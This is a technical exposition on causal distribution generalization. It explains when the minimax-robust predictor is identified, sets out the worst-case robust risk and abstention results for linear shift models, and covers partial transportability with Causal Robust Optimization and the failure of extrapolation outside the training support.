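Choosing the minimax predictor for the wrong model gives a robust risk 8.1 above the optimum in either case. The robust risk is a quadratic function with the same curvature, M_test + Σ_η, in both models, so the excess is 10 × 0.9² in each. The compromise (1.5, 0.55) is 2.025 above the optimum in both, and no predictor has a smaller excess in both. By the formal definition in the first section, distribution generalization therefore fails for every ε below 2.025, even if these two models are the only candidates. But any α = (0, t) gives a model that fits, with minimax predictor (1.5, 0.1 + 0.9t), so the second coefficient could be any number.

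The ambiguity matters more when the new shift is larger. If the shift's second moment is at most m, confusing the two models raises the worst-case error by m²/(1 + m), which is about 0.01 for m = 0.1, 0.5 for m = 1 and 99 for m = 100. An analyst who expects only slight changes in the dosing of the second drug can probably accept the ambiguity.

Anchor regression gives the second dose a coefficient of 1 for every γ, so increasing the penalty does not help. If model 1 is true, anchor regression's error grows in proportion to the second moment of the new shift.

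Seeing the new hospital's doses without its outcomes would not distinguish between the two models either, since both imply the same distribution of doses. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) makes the general point that data can reveal a shift in the inputs, but a shift in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is not inherently identifiable.

If the inputs are correlated, the ambiguity can spread to other coefficients. Suppose the two input noises have a correlation of 0.5. Moving from one model to its rival with α = (0, 1) then changes the minimax predictor by (−0.46, 0.92). This leaves the analyst unsure about the coefficient on the first dose as well, even though the training data determine the first drug's causal effect.

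### Causal coefficients, robust risk and minimiser

Three questions are easily confused: whether the data determine the causal coefficients, whether they determine the robust risk of each predictor, and whether they determine the predictor that minimises that risk.

The data determine the causal coefficients only if S is the whole input space. Kostin and colleagues point out that this is the full-rank condition from instrumental variable regression, a method that uses exogenous variation to estimate causal effects. When this condition holds, the robust risk and its minimiser are identified for every M_test.

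When S is smaller, the training data don't determine the causal coefficients, but they still determine the minimax predictor as long as the test shifts lie in S. If the new hospital in the example shifts the first dose instead of the second, again with a second moment of up to 9, the minimax predictor is (1.05, 1) in both models.

For a general M_test, replacing the model with coefficients β^S by the one with coefficients β^S + α changes the robust risk of a predictor b by

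$$\alpha^\top M_{\text{test}}\,\alpha + 2\,\alpha^\top M_{\text{test}}(\beta^S-b) .$$

Both terms are zero if M_testα = 0, which holds for every α when the test shifts lie in S. Otherwise, the second term depends on b, so the change in risk differs between predictors and can reverse their ranking.

In this model, with every α allowed, the robust risk and its minimiser are therefore either both identified or both unidentified. In other settings, one can be identified without the other. For example, if the new hospital also measured the outcome with an unknown amount of independent random error, every predictor's risk would rise by the same unknown amount, but the minimiser would not change.

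It is also possible to know the lowest achievable risk without knowing which predictor achieves it. A third model, with causal coefficients (1, 2), noise covariance (0.5, −1) and noise variance 2, fits the training data as well as the other two. For the shift in the second dose, its lowest robust risk is 1.65, the same as in model 1, but its minimax predictor is (1.5, 1.9) instead of (1.5, 0.1). An analyst who knew the strength of the confounding but not its sign would know how well the best predictor performs, but not which predictor it is.

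### What counts as a new direction

S consists of directions, not individual inputs. Suppose each training hospital shifts both doses by the same amount. Then S contains only multiples of (1, 1), and the data determine only the sum of the two causal effects. With suitable noise, the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well. But if a new hospital raises only the first dose by one unit, the average outcome rises by 1 under (1, 0) and doesn't change under (0, 1). Checking the inputs one at a time would miss this problem, because both doses vary between hospitals.

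The same applies to a test shift that is only partly new. If the training hospitals shift only the first dose, S does not contain the shift at a new hospital that raises both doses by three units each. Kostin and colleagues assume that M_test splits into a part inside S and a part orthogonal to it, but this joint shift does not split that way. The analyst can still cover it with a larger set that does, such as one allowing a second moment of up to 18 in every direction, but that set also protects against many shifts that will never occur.

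A training shift in variance also adds a direction to S, so the guarantee can cover changes in the average dose even if that average was the same in all training hospitals. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a method that is not expected to extrapolate to changes in the mean when the training environments have equal means, because it relies on affine combinations of the training distributions, and combining distributions with the same mean cannot produce a different one. The linear shift model can cover such changes because it assumes that a unit of the drug has the same effect whether it comes from a change in the hospital's average or from variation between patients.

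Even a tiny training shift puts a direction into S if data are unlimited, but the shift may be nearly useless with real samples. Suppose that model 1 is true, that the first drug's effect is already known, and that two hospitals differ by 0.1 in their average second dose. With 100 patients in each hospital, the standard error of the second drug's estimated effect is about 2, so the analyst cannot tell an effect of 0 from an effect of 1. With 10,000 patients in each, the standard error falls to about 0.2.

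The analyst must also estimate S, and sampling error makes the estimated covariances differ at least slightly in every direction. Kostin and colleagues note that the analyst can recover S if the rank of each shift is known, or if the real shifts are large enough that discarding small eigenvalues separates them from the noise.

### Without an unshifted reference environment

If no training hospital is unshifted, any of them can serve as the reference. Kostin and colleagues centre all the others on its mean and treat its own variation as part of the input noise. Let μ_e and Σ_e be the mean and covariance of the shift in environment e. The directions that count are then those in the ranges of the matrices

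$$\Sigma_e-\Sigma_{\text{ref}}+(\mu_e-\mu_{\text{ref}})(\mu_e-\mu_{\text{ref}})^\top .$$

The proposition carries over with this new S and with Σ_η + Σ_ref in place of Σ_η.

As a result, the analyst learns nothing from a shift that all training environments share. Suppose model 1 is true and every training hospital adds variation with a variance of 3 to the second dose, for reasons unrelated to the patients' condition. The dose now has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the outcome. Confounding with no drug effect, as in model 1, explains this covariance as well as a drug effect of 0.25 with no confounding. The analyst could tell the two explanations apart with data from a single hospital without the extra variation, by checking whether the covariance falls along with the variance.

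The guarantee covers only shifts relative to the reference, and an independent shift can only add variance, so a hospital that varies the dose less than the reference does is not covered. If a new hospital dropped the extra variation, the best coefficient on the second dose would be 1 if the drug has no effect, and 0.25 if its effect is 0.25. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the training environment with the smallest total variance as the reference, which makes such cases rarer.

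The causal regularization of Berarducci and colleagues can also leave the coefficients undetermined while the risk is determined. If the matrix G₁ − G₂ in the equation for its limiting coefficients is singular, the equation has either infinitely many solutions or none. When there are infinitely many, they differ only by vectors that the matrix maps to zero, and Berarducci and colleagues prove that they all have the same robustness penalty. For the case with no solution, they propose adding nonlinear functions of the inputs, such as splines. In the linear shift model β* is always a solution, so if there were none with unlimited data, that model would be ruled out.

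### What the result assumes

The proposition requires that environments shift only the inputs. If a training environment also adds a shift A_Y to the outcome, and the outcome does not affect the inputs, E[XY] changes by M_eβ* + E[A A_Y] instead of M_eβ*. If the two shifts are related, the data no longer identify β*, even inside S.

Berarducci and colleagues simulate a case of this kind, in which X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and a hidden variable affects both X₁ and Y. One of the two environments shifts X₁, X₂ and Y. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the estimated limit of their method is (0.44, −0.92). X₂ gets a large coefficient because it carries information about the shift in Y.

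The DRIG guarantee of Shen and colleagues shows that such a predictor can still be robust to further shifts of the same kind. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* likewise predicts stable performance under shifts in hidden or target variables if the training environments contained such shifts. The span of the training shifts must therefore include directions in which the outcome and the hidden causes move, and the analyst cannot identify these directions from the inputs alone.

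The shift must also be independent of the noise. Suppose a new hospital keeps its average first dose unchanged but gives more of the drug to sicker patients. This changes the covariance between the dose and the outcome noise by an amount that the training moments do not determine. The minimax predictor may then be unidentified, even though only the first dose changed and it had also shifted in training.

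Finally, the rival models must be real possibilities. All of them are mathematically possible, because ξ − αᵀη is a legitimate noise variable for every α and the noise covariance matrix is therefore always valid. Only outside knowledge can narrow the set. In the example, if the analyst knows that the vector of causal coefficients has length at most √2, then t lies between −1 and 1, and the second coefficient of the minimax predictor lies between −0.8 and 1.

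Knowing that there is no confounding in the new directions removes the ambiguity altogether. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the directions orthogonal to S. If Uᵀη is uncorrelated with the outcome noise, then only

$$\alpha = U\,(U^\top\Sigma_\eta U)^{-1}\,U^\top\Sigma^S_{\eta\xi}$$

remains. In the example this is α = (0, 1), which gives model 2 and the predictor (1.5, 1). The analyst could defend the assumption if, say, the training hospitals had assigned the second dose by lottery. The data cannot confirm it, because exactly one of the equivalent models has this property whatever the truth is, and it fits no better than the rest. Weaker knowledge helps in proportion. If the covariance between the second dose's noise and the outcome noise is at most 0.2 in absolute value, the second coefficient of the minimax predictor lies between 0.82 and 1.18.

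*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) restricts the outcome noise differently and needs only one training distribution. It assumes that this noise is independent of the causal function's value, though the noise may be correlated with individual inputs. The causal function then has the same expected squared error at every predicted value, and the method looks for the most accurate function with this property. To guarantee that the method finds the causal function, the paper also assumes that no function with this property is correlated with the outcome noise.

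The additional assumption can fail when the data are jointly Gaussian. The least-squares residual is then independent of all the inputs, so least squares also has constant expected error, and no function is more accurate. If we make both models in the example fully Gaussian and remove the confounding of the first dose, the noise covariances become (0, 1) and (0, 0). The outcome noise is then independent of the causal function in both models, and the method returns the coefficients (1, 1) for each. These are the causal coefficients in model 2 but not in model 1. Yang and colleagues note that the assumption separating the two cases cannot be tested from a single distribution.

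## The best guarantee when the predictor is not identified

If outside knowledge does not settle which of the equivalent models is true, an analyst can still ask how badly each predictor might do in any of them. Kostin and colleagues turn this into a criterion, the worst-case robust risk. It is the largest robust risk that a predictor has over all models that fit the training distributions:

$$R_{\text{wc}}(b) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{eq}}} R_{\text{rob}}(b;\theta) ,$$

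where Θ_eq is the set of those models. The robust risk is already a maximum over test shifts, so minimising R_wc guards against the worst shift and the worst model together. The training distributions determine Θ_eq, so they determine R_wc even when they leave the robust risk open. Its smallest value over all b is the best guarantee that any linear predictor can have with these training distributions, however many patients each hospital contributes. If the test shifts lie in S, all the models in Θ_eq give the same robust risk, and R_wc is equal to it.

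### A penalty for new directions

In the linear shift model, Kostin and colleagues derive a formula for R_wc when the allowed test shifts split into familiar and new directions:

$$M_{\text{test}} = \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top .$$

The range of M_seen lies in S. The columns of **R** form an orthonormal basis for the new directions, which are orthogonal to S. The number γ sets the strength of the familiar shifts, and γ′ is the largest mean squared shift along any new direction.

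The formula also requires a limit on the causal coefficients. As the previous section showed, one can add any vector α orthogonal to S to the causal coefficients and still fit the training data. The longer α is, the more a shift in a new direction can move the outcome. Without a limit on α, every predictor has an infinite worst-case robust risk, and the criterion cannot rank them. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that β* has length at most C. The training data determine its component β^S, so the rest can have length at most

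$$C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2} .$$

Their Theorem 3.1 then states that

$$R_{\text{wc}}(b) = \gamma'\big(C_{\text{ker}} + \|\mathbf{R}^\top b\|\big)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^S-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S-b) + R_0(b) .$$

In a conference presentation, Kostin and colleagues call these the non-identifiability term, the invariance term and the reference risk. The reference risk R_0(b) is the expected squared error in the unshifted training environment. The invariance term grows as b moves away from the causal coefficients in familiar directions, and anchor regression and DRIG use the same kind of penalty. Only the non-identifiability term is new, and it depends on ‖**R**ᵀb‖, the predictor's weight on the new directions.

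The formula follows from the previous section's expression for how the robust risk of b changes when one adds α to β^S. Since α is orthogonal to S, M_seen drops out, and **R**ᵀβ^S is zero. The change is therefore

$$\gamma'\big(\|\mathbf{R}^\top\alpha\|^2 - 2\,(\mathbf{R}^\top\alpha)^\top(\mathbf{R}^\top b)\big) .$$

This is largest when α has the full length C_ker and points opposite to the predictor's weight on the new directions. It then equals γ′(C_ker² + 2C_ker‖**R**ᵀb‖). Adding the γ′‖**R**ᵀb‖² already in the robust risk under β^S gives γ′(C_ker + ‖**R**ᵀb‖)². For a predictor with a positive coefficient on a newly shifted dose, the worst case is therefore a drug that lowers the outcome as much as the bound allows.

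The analyst chooses C, γ and γ′ and estimates the rest from the training data. To estimate β^S, the analyst can run anchor regression or DRIG with a very large penalty and project the result onto S. If the analyst doesn't know which new directions might shift, **R** can span everything orthogonal to S. The objective is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum. Kostin and colleagues prove that the estimated predictor converges to the true minimiser as the data grow, if the estimates of β^S, M_seen and the new directions also converge.

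### The dosing example with a bounded effect

In the example of the previous section, the training hospitals shift only the first of two doses. The training data give β^S = (1, 0), and least squares in the unshifted hospital gives the coefficients (1.5, 1), with an error of 0.75. Suppose again that the causal coefficients have length at most √2. Then C_ker = 1, and the effect of the second drug lies between −1 and 1. If the new hospital shifts only the second dose, with a second moment of up to γ′, the theorem gives

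$$R_{\text{wc}}(b) = \gamma'(1+|b_2|)^2 + 0.75 + (b_1-1.5)^2 + (b_2-1)^2 .$$

The best first coefficient is 1.5 for every γ′. For the second coefficient, the reference risk favours 1 and the penalty favours 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b_2 = \frac{1-\gamma'}{1+\gamma'} \quad\text{if } \gamma' < 1, \qquad b_2 = 0 \quad\text{if } \gamma' \ge 1 .$$

| Largest second moment of the new shift, γ′ | Best second coefficient | Best guarantee | Guarantee of (1.5, 1) |
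|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 10.75 | 36.75 |

At γ′ = 9, the best predictor is (1.5, 0). It ignores the second dose because the second drug's effect could be 1 or −1, and any nonzero coefficient would increase the error if the true effect has the other sign. The drug's unknown effect still contributes 9 of the 10.75 guarantee. The remaining 1.75 is the error of (1.5, 0) in the unshifted hospital, where least squares has an error of 0.75. For comparison, predicting the average outcome for every patient has a guarantee of 13.

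The next table gives the robust risk of several predictors at γ′ = 9 for three possible effects of the second drug.

| Second coefficient (the first is 1.5) | Effect −1 | Effect 0 | Effect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.75 | 1.75 | 10.75 |
| 0.1 | 12.45 | 1.65 | 8.85 |
| 0.55 | 22.58 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 36.75 | 9.75 | 0.75 |

Comparing predictors by how far their risk exceeds the optimum in each model, as in the previous section, gives a slightly different answer. With effects between −1 and 1, the risk of the coefficient 0.1 is never more than 8.1 above the optimum, whereas that of 0 can be 10 above. Minimising the worst-case robust risk gives more weight to models in which even the best predictor does badly. An analyst who needs an upper limit on the error would probably prefer 0, and one who cares about accuracy lost relative to the optimum might prefer 0.1.

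Kostin and colleagues describe a zero weight of this kind as abstaining in the new directions. A predictor can abstain without dropping an input. For example, if the training hospitals had always changed both doses by the same amount, the new direction would be (1, −1), and abstaining would mean giving both doses the same coefficient. The predictor can also keep using directions that never shifted in training, as long as they cannot shift in the new hospital either.

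Familiar shifts raise the guarantee much less. If the new hospital may also shift the first dose with a second moment of up to 9, the first coefficient falls to 1.05 and the guarantee rises from 10.75 to 10.98. The guarantee never exceeds 11 however large the shifts in the first dose become, but it grows without limit in proportion to γ′.

### When to abstain

In the example, abstaining becomes optimal at γ′ = 1. Raising b_2 from 0 to a small weight ε lowers the reference risk by about 2ε and raises the penalty by about 2γ′C_kerε. This lowers the total only if γ′ is below 1/C_ker, which is 1 here.

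For the general case, Kostin and colleagues prove that abstaining is optimal whenever

$$\gamma' \ge \frac{(\kappa+1)\,\|\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\Sigma^S_{\eta\xi}\|}{C_{\text{ker}}} ,$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_η. In the example, κ, C_ker and the norm in the numerator are all 1, so the formula gives 2 instead of 1. The proof uses an upper bound on a gradient, which makes the condition sufficient but not necessary. Between 1 and 2, abstaining is already optimal, although the general formula does not guarantee it.

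Below the threshold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk, because the minimiser generally has no closed form. In the example, we can solve for the minimiser because the two dose noises are uncorrelated.

### If the bound on the causal effects is wrong

The training data can show that C is too small only if C is less than the length of β^S. Every larger value is compatible with the data, so the analyst has to defend the choice on other grounds. Kostin and colleagues set C_ker to 1 in their gene-expression study.

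If C is too small, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the analyst uses C_ker = 1 but each unit of the second drug actually raises the outcome by 2. At γ′ = 9, the predictor (1.5, 0) has a robust risk of 37.75 instead of the guaranteed 10.75. A better value of C would have changed the guarantee but not the predictor, because above the threshold the best predictor is the same for every C.

For small shifts, C does affect the choice. With γ′ = 0.25, the best second coefficient is 0.6 if C_ker = 1 and 0 if C_ker = 4. An analyst who is too cautious about the drug's effect therefore ignores a useful input, and the error in an unshifted hospital rises from 0.91 to 1.75.

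The bound also depends on the units of measurement. C limits the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, so switching one of two doses from milligrams to grams can greatly change the set of models allowed. The analyst should choose units in which it is reasonable to treat effects of the same numerical size as equally plausible.

### How much anchor regression and least squares lose

Anchor regression protects against familiar shifts, but it can put any amount of weight on new directions. Write

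$$k_\gamma = \big\|\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top(\Sigma_\eta+\gamma M_{\text{anchor}})^{-1}\Sigma^S_{\eta\xi}\big\|$$

for this weight, where M_anchor is the average second moment of the training shifts. For pooled least squares, the case γ = 1, the weight is k_1. Corollary 3.2 of Kostin and colleagues compares the two methods with the best predictor when the familiar test shifts have second moment up to γM_anchor:

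| Predictor | Worst-case robust risk |
|---|---|
| Anchor regression | γ′(C_ker + k_γ)² + c₁(γ) |
| Pooled least squares | γ′(C_ker + k_1)² + c₂(γ) |
| Best achievable, for γ′ above the threshold | γ′C_ker² + c₃(γ) |

The terms c₁, c₂ and c₃ do not depend on γ′. Anchor regression keeps its advantage over least squares in the familiar directions but has no general advantage in the new ones, where all three risks grow linearly. Kostin and colleagues derive the same result for DRIG, with its own matrix in place of M_anchor.

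In the dosing example, both methods give the second dose a coefficient of 1. Their worst-case risk therefore grows by 4 for every unit increase in γ′, compared with 1 for the predictor that abstains.

Anchor regression remains near-optimal when the new shifts are small. It minimises the risk at γ′ = 0, so its risk and the best achievable risk initially rise with the same slope, (C_ker + k_γ)². In the example, at γ′ = 0.1, anchor regression guarantees a risk of 1.15, and the best achievable guarantee is 1.11. Anchor regression is also optimal for larger new shifts if k_γ is zero, because it then abstains anyway.

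If C_ker is large, the relative loss is small for any γ′. For large new shifts, the risk of anchor regression is about (1 + k_γ/C_ker)² times the best achievable risk. This ratio is 4 in the example and would be 1.21 with C_ker = 10. If the analyst knows almost nothing about the effects of the newly shifted inputs, every predictor has a poor guarantee, and abstaining improves it only slightly.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the comparison on simulated Gaussian data with 15 inputs and six shifted training environments. They chose causal coefficients that fit the training data but were as unfavourable as possible in the directions without training shifts. The test data combined strong shifts in familiar directions with shifts in two new ones. As γ′ increased from 0 to 2, every method's error rose linearly, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares. The error of the estimated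 worst-case robust predictor stayed close to the theoretical lower bound.

### Partial transportability

The linear model gives a simple formula, but many outcomes are categorical, and a variable's effect often depends on the values of other variables. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), which is concurrent with the work of Kostin and colleagues, applies the same worst-case principle to discrete variables. It assumes nothing about the form of the functions relating the variables, but it requires the analyst to supply a causal diagram.

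In the diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden cause. For each training environment, the analyst marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the target, the environment where the predictor will be used. Marked mechanisms may differ in any way, but an unmarked variable must have the same function and noise distribution in both environments.

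These assumptions often don't determine a predictor's error in the target, but they may still limit it. Jalaldoust and colleagues call a quantity partially transportable if the training distributions and the diagram give an upper bound on it that holds in every compatible model of the target. For quantities between 0 and 1, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a stricter definition that requires an interval narrower than the full range. The difference matters for classification, where an upper bound of 100% on the error always holds but is useless.

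To compute the bound, one has to search over all compatible models, including models with hidden variables of any kind. Canonical models, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1997, make this search finite. If X and Y are binary and X causes Y, then only four functions can produce Y from X:

- Y is always 0
- Y is always 1
- Y equals X
- Y is the opposite of X

Whatever the hidden variables are, in any given case they only determine the value of X and which of these functions applies. A random pair (R_X, R_Y) can therefore replace them, where R_X is the value of X and R_Y is the function for Y. A joint distribution over the eight possible pairs describes the whole model, and hidden confounding appears as dependence between R_X and R_Y.

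The upper bound is the largest error the predictor can have in the target, found by optimising over one canonical model for each training environment and one for the target. Each training model must reproduce its training distribution. If a variable has no mark, its R must have the same distribution in the training environment and the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this upper bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds in every compatible model.

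### The bow example

Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-variable diagram called the bow, in which X causes Y and a hidden variable affects both. The target shares its mechanism for Y with the first of two training environments and its mechanism for X with the second. The classifier predicts that Y is the opposite of X, and its error is 9.5% in the first environment and 5.5% in the second.

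The first environment has these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| X = 1 | 0.7225 | 0.0475 |

In the second environment, X equals 1 with probability 0.14, so the same must be true in the target.

In the model that generated the data, Y is the opposite of X in 90.5% of cases and equal to X in the rest. If this is the true mechanism for Y, the classifier's error is 9.5% in any target. But a rival model fits the first environment equally well:

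- In 72.25% of cases Y is always 0, and these cases all have X = 1.
- In 18.25% of cases Y is always 1, and these cases all have X = 0.
- In the remaining 9.5% Y equals X, and half of these cases have X = 1.

Here X has no effect on Y in most cases, and the hidden variable accounts for nearly all of the association. The three groups keep their sizes in the target, but the hidden variable may now affect X differently. Suppose all the cases with X = 1, which make up 14% of the target, belong to the group in which Y is always 1. The classifier is then wrong for those cases (0.14), for the whole group in which Y is always 0 (0.7225), and for the whole group in which Y equals X (0.095), so its error is 0.9575.

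No compatible target gives this classifier a larger error. Always predicting Y = 1 has the same upper bound on its error, while always predicting Y = 0 and predicting that Y equals X can each be wrong in every case. The diagram and the two training distributions therefore give no useful guarantee for any of the four possible classifiers.

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a much lower worst-case error of 0.18 for predicting the opposite of X, but their numerical search evidently did not reach the target described above. Their second method, which samples compatible models at random, gave a similar figure, probably because it rarely produces such an extreme arrangement. Thus 0.18 is the error in the worst target they found, not an upper bound. This is a practical weakness of the approach, because an incomplete search makes a predictor look safer than it is.

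### Searching for the predictor with the lowest bound

For problems with more variables, canonical models quickly become too large. A binary variable with k binary causes has 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible functions, which is 65,536 for four causes and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ten. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism by a neural network. Where the diagram requires two environments to share a mechanism, they use the same network for both. They train the networks to fit the training data while making the predictor's error in the target as large as possible.

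If a group of variables has the same mechanisms in the target as in one of the training environments, one can estimate that part of the target distribution directly from the training data and search only over the rest. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* similarly splits the quantity of interest into causal factors and bounds only those that the data do not determine.

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) uses this search to choose a predictor. It starts with any classifier, finds the compatible target in which that classifier does worst, and generates data from that target. It then trains a new classifier to minimise the largest error over all the targets found so far, and searches for the worst target again. The procedure stops when the classifier's error on the new target exceeds its largest error on the earlier ones by no more than a small tolerance δ.

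Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, for discrete variables and with enough data, the procedure stops and returns a classifier whose worst-case error is within δ of the best possible. CRO's classifier has the smallest possible maximum error on the generated targets. Because these targets are all compatible with the assumptions, no classifier can have a worst-case error below that maximum. When the procedure stops, the worst-case error of CRO's classifier is at most δ above it. The proof assumes that each search finds the true worst case, but the bow example shows that a search can miss it in practice.

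### Experiments with Causal Robust Optimization

One of the simulations has ten binary causes of Y. Y is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable flips it in 20% of cases. A further variable W is a noisy copy of the hidden variable. Z equals Y in 90% of cases and W in the other 10%. The mechanisms for the ten causes and for W may change in the target, but those for Y and Z may not. The authors compared three classifiers in the two training environments and one particular target:

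| Inputs of the classifier | Error in training environment 1 | Error in training environment 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The search found a compatible target in which the first classifier has an error of 90%. CRO returned the classifier that uses only Z, for which it found a worst-case error of 5%. The true worst case may be higher, but it cannot exceed 10%, because Z equals Y at least 90% of the time in every compatible target. The best predictor here therefore uses an effect of Y and none of its causes, and its 10% guarantee is better than the causal predictor's 20%.

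In another simulation, the task is to predict Alzheimer's disease at a hospital with no data of its own, where the mechanism for blood pressure may differ. Two predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case, while a predictor based on a symptom of the disease did better. In a simulation about smoking and lung cancer, the mechanism for smoking could change. All three predictors had a worst-case squared error of about 0.4, whether or not they used smoking status.

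The largest experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to say whether the digit is at least five. Red goes with the higher digits in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the mechanism for colour may change in the target. The authors estimated the worst-case error of classifiers trained in several ways:

| Training method | Worst-case error found |
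|---|---|
| Minimising the average error | 0.95 |
| Minimising the largest error over the training environments | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation with the same best classifier in every training environment | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Training on greyscale images | 0.25 |
| CRO | 0.25 |

CRO needed only a few rounds. The first generated target linked green with the higher digits, so the next classifier learned to rely on that link. The second target reversed the link. To do well on both, the third classifier had to ignore colour, and it reached an error of about 0.25.

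Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is unequal, because CRO received a diagram that marked the colour mechanism as unreliable and the other training methods cannot use such information. An analyst who knew that colour was unreliable could instead have converted the images to greyscale, which gave the same worst-case error as CRO. The experiment does show that CRO can find this solution from the diagram without being told to discard colour.

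### What the two approaches assume

Kostin and colleagues' method requires only means and covariances, not a causal diagram, but it assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is linear and that the shifts are independent of the noise. The analyst must also supply limits on the size of the test shifts and of the causal coefficients. With discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues' method needs neither limit, because a classifier's error can't exceed 100%, but it requires a complete causal diagram that marks every mechanism that might change.

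The linear shift model also rules out a hospital that starts giving more of a drug to sicker patients, whereas a marked mechanism in a diagram may change in this way. The bow example depends on such a change, since the hidden variable influences X differently in the target. Allowing these changes makes the guarantee apply more widely but can make the bound too weak to use.

In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis (2026) works with limited perturbations of the mechanisms instead. The method also starts from a known set of mechanisms that may differ, and it gives bounds for targets with no data. The analyst must specify how large the perturbations can be, much as the linear method requires a value for γ′.

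If the analyst forgets to mark a mechanism that changes, the bound can fail in the same way as when C is too small. Marking every mechanism avoids this mistake, but the training data then provide no information about the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable diagram is hard to write down for images and text. Colored MNIST is an exception because the experimenters created the colours and knew how they depended on the digit.

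## Nonlinear models: test inputs outside the training support

The guarantees for linear models depend on the directions of the training shifts, not their size, because a slope learned from a small shift also holds for a large one. With a flexible function, the values at doses between 0 and 10 do not determine the value at 12, even if dose was the variable that the hospitals varied. The guarantees for such functions therefore depend on the support of the training inputs, which is the region of values they take.

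### Test inputs inside the support

Proposition 4.3 of Christiansen and colleagues states that the training distribution admits distribution generalization under three conditions:

- The interventions keep the inputs inside the training support.
- The causal function f is identified on that support, so all models that fit the training data agree on f(x) for every x in it.
- The set of interventions is well-behaved.

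A set of interventions is well-behaved if at least one of them is confounding-removing, meaning that it makes X independent of the hidden causes, or if all of them are confounding-preserving. A confounding-preserving intervention may compute X in a new way from Z, g(Z), the old input noise η and fresh independent randomness, but the hidden causes can affect X only through η. Examples include adding two units to every dose and doubling η, which makes the hospital respond twice as strongly to everything η contains.

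If the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, f is a minimax predictor, as the first section showed, and the training data determine its value at every possible test input. If all the interventions are confounding-preserving, another function may be minimax, but the analyst can compute it. The training data determine g(Z), the mean of X given Z, so each patient's record gives η = X − g(Z) and ξ = Y − f(X). The data therefore identify the joint distribution of Z, η and ξ, including the dependence between the two noise terms. To find an intervention's effect, the analyst draws Z, η and ξ from this distribution, computes the new X and sets Y = f(X) + ξ. As long as the new X lies in the support, all models that fit the training data give the same result, and hence the same minimax problem.

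Prediction can fail even inside the training support if the interventions are not well-behaved, and some predictors do not require f to be identified. Later sections cover both cases.

The support condition is easy to violate. If training doses range from 0 to 10, a hospital that adds two units to every dose will give some patients 12. With normally distributed noise, the support is the whole line, and the proposition formally covers shifts of any size. But a sample of 10,000 standard normal doses has about a 0.3% chance of containing a value above 5. Christiansen and colleagues point out that real samples always lie in a bounded region, so predicting beyond it requires restricting the function class.

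### Why every predictor can fail outside the support

Proposition 4.7 covers the case without such a restriction, where f can be any continuous function. Suppose some intervention in the set gives probability at least p to an open set B of inputs at some distance from the training support. Let h be any predictor, and let s² be the variance of ξ. The proof constructs a rival model in which h predicts badly.

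1. Choose a continuous function f̃ that equals f on the training support and equals h + t on B, for some large number t. Such a function exists because there is a gap between B and the support in which it can move from one to the other.
2. Replace f by f̃ and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The training inputs never fall in B or in the gap, so the training distribution stays the same.
3. On B, the residual of h is now t + ξ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected squared error of h under the intervention is at least pt² − 2ts√p, which equals (t√p − s)² − s².
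4. In the rival model, f̃ is the causal function and has error s² under every intervention. The best robust risk is therefore at most s².
5. The robust risk of h exceeds the best possible by at least (t√p − s)² − 2s², which grows without limit as t increases.

For example, suppose that the noise variance is 1 and that a new hospital gives doses in B to a quarter of its patients. The excess is at least 7 if f̃ is 8 units above h on B, and at least 2,399 if f̃ is 100 units above.

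The argument does not depend on confounding, since even a trial that randomized doses would provide no information about doses it did not include. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make a similar point without a causal model. The conditional distribution of Y given X is unique only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero in training. If a new environment gives such a set positive probability, the conditional distribution can be defined arbitrarily there, which makes the average over the new environment arbitrary too. They show that this undermines an earlier error bound for classifiers, because one of its terms compares the labelling functions of the two environments at inputs that only one of them contains.

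Every method returns some prediction outside the support, and the choice of method amounts to an assumption about f. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted three standard methods to data from a cubic function with inputs between −2 and 2. Outside this range, the linear method's predictions continued in a straight line, those of the forest of decision trees stayed constant, and the neural network's were arbitrary, although it had fitted the training data almost perfectly. They also cite a result by Dong and Ma, who showed that two-layer neural networks can match exactly on one distribution and differ greatly on a wider one.

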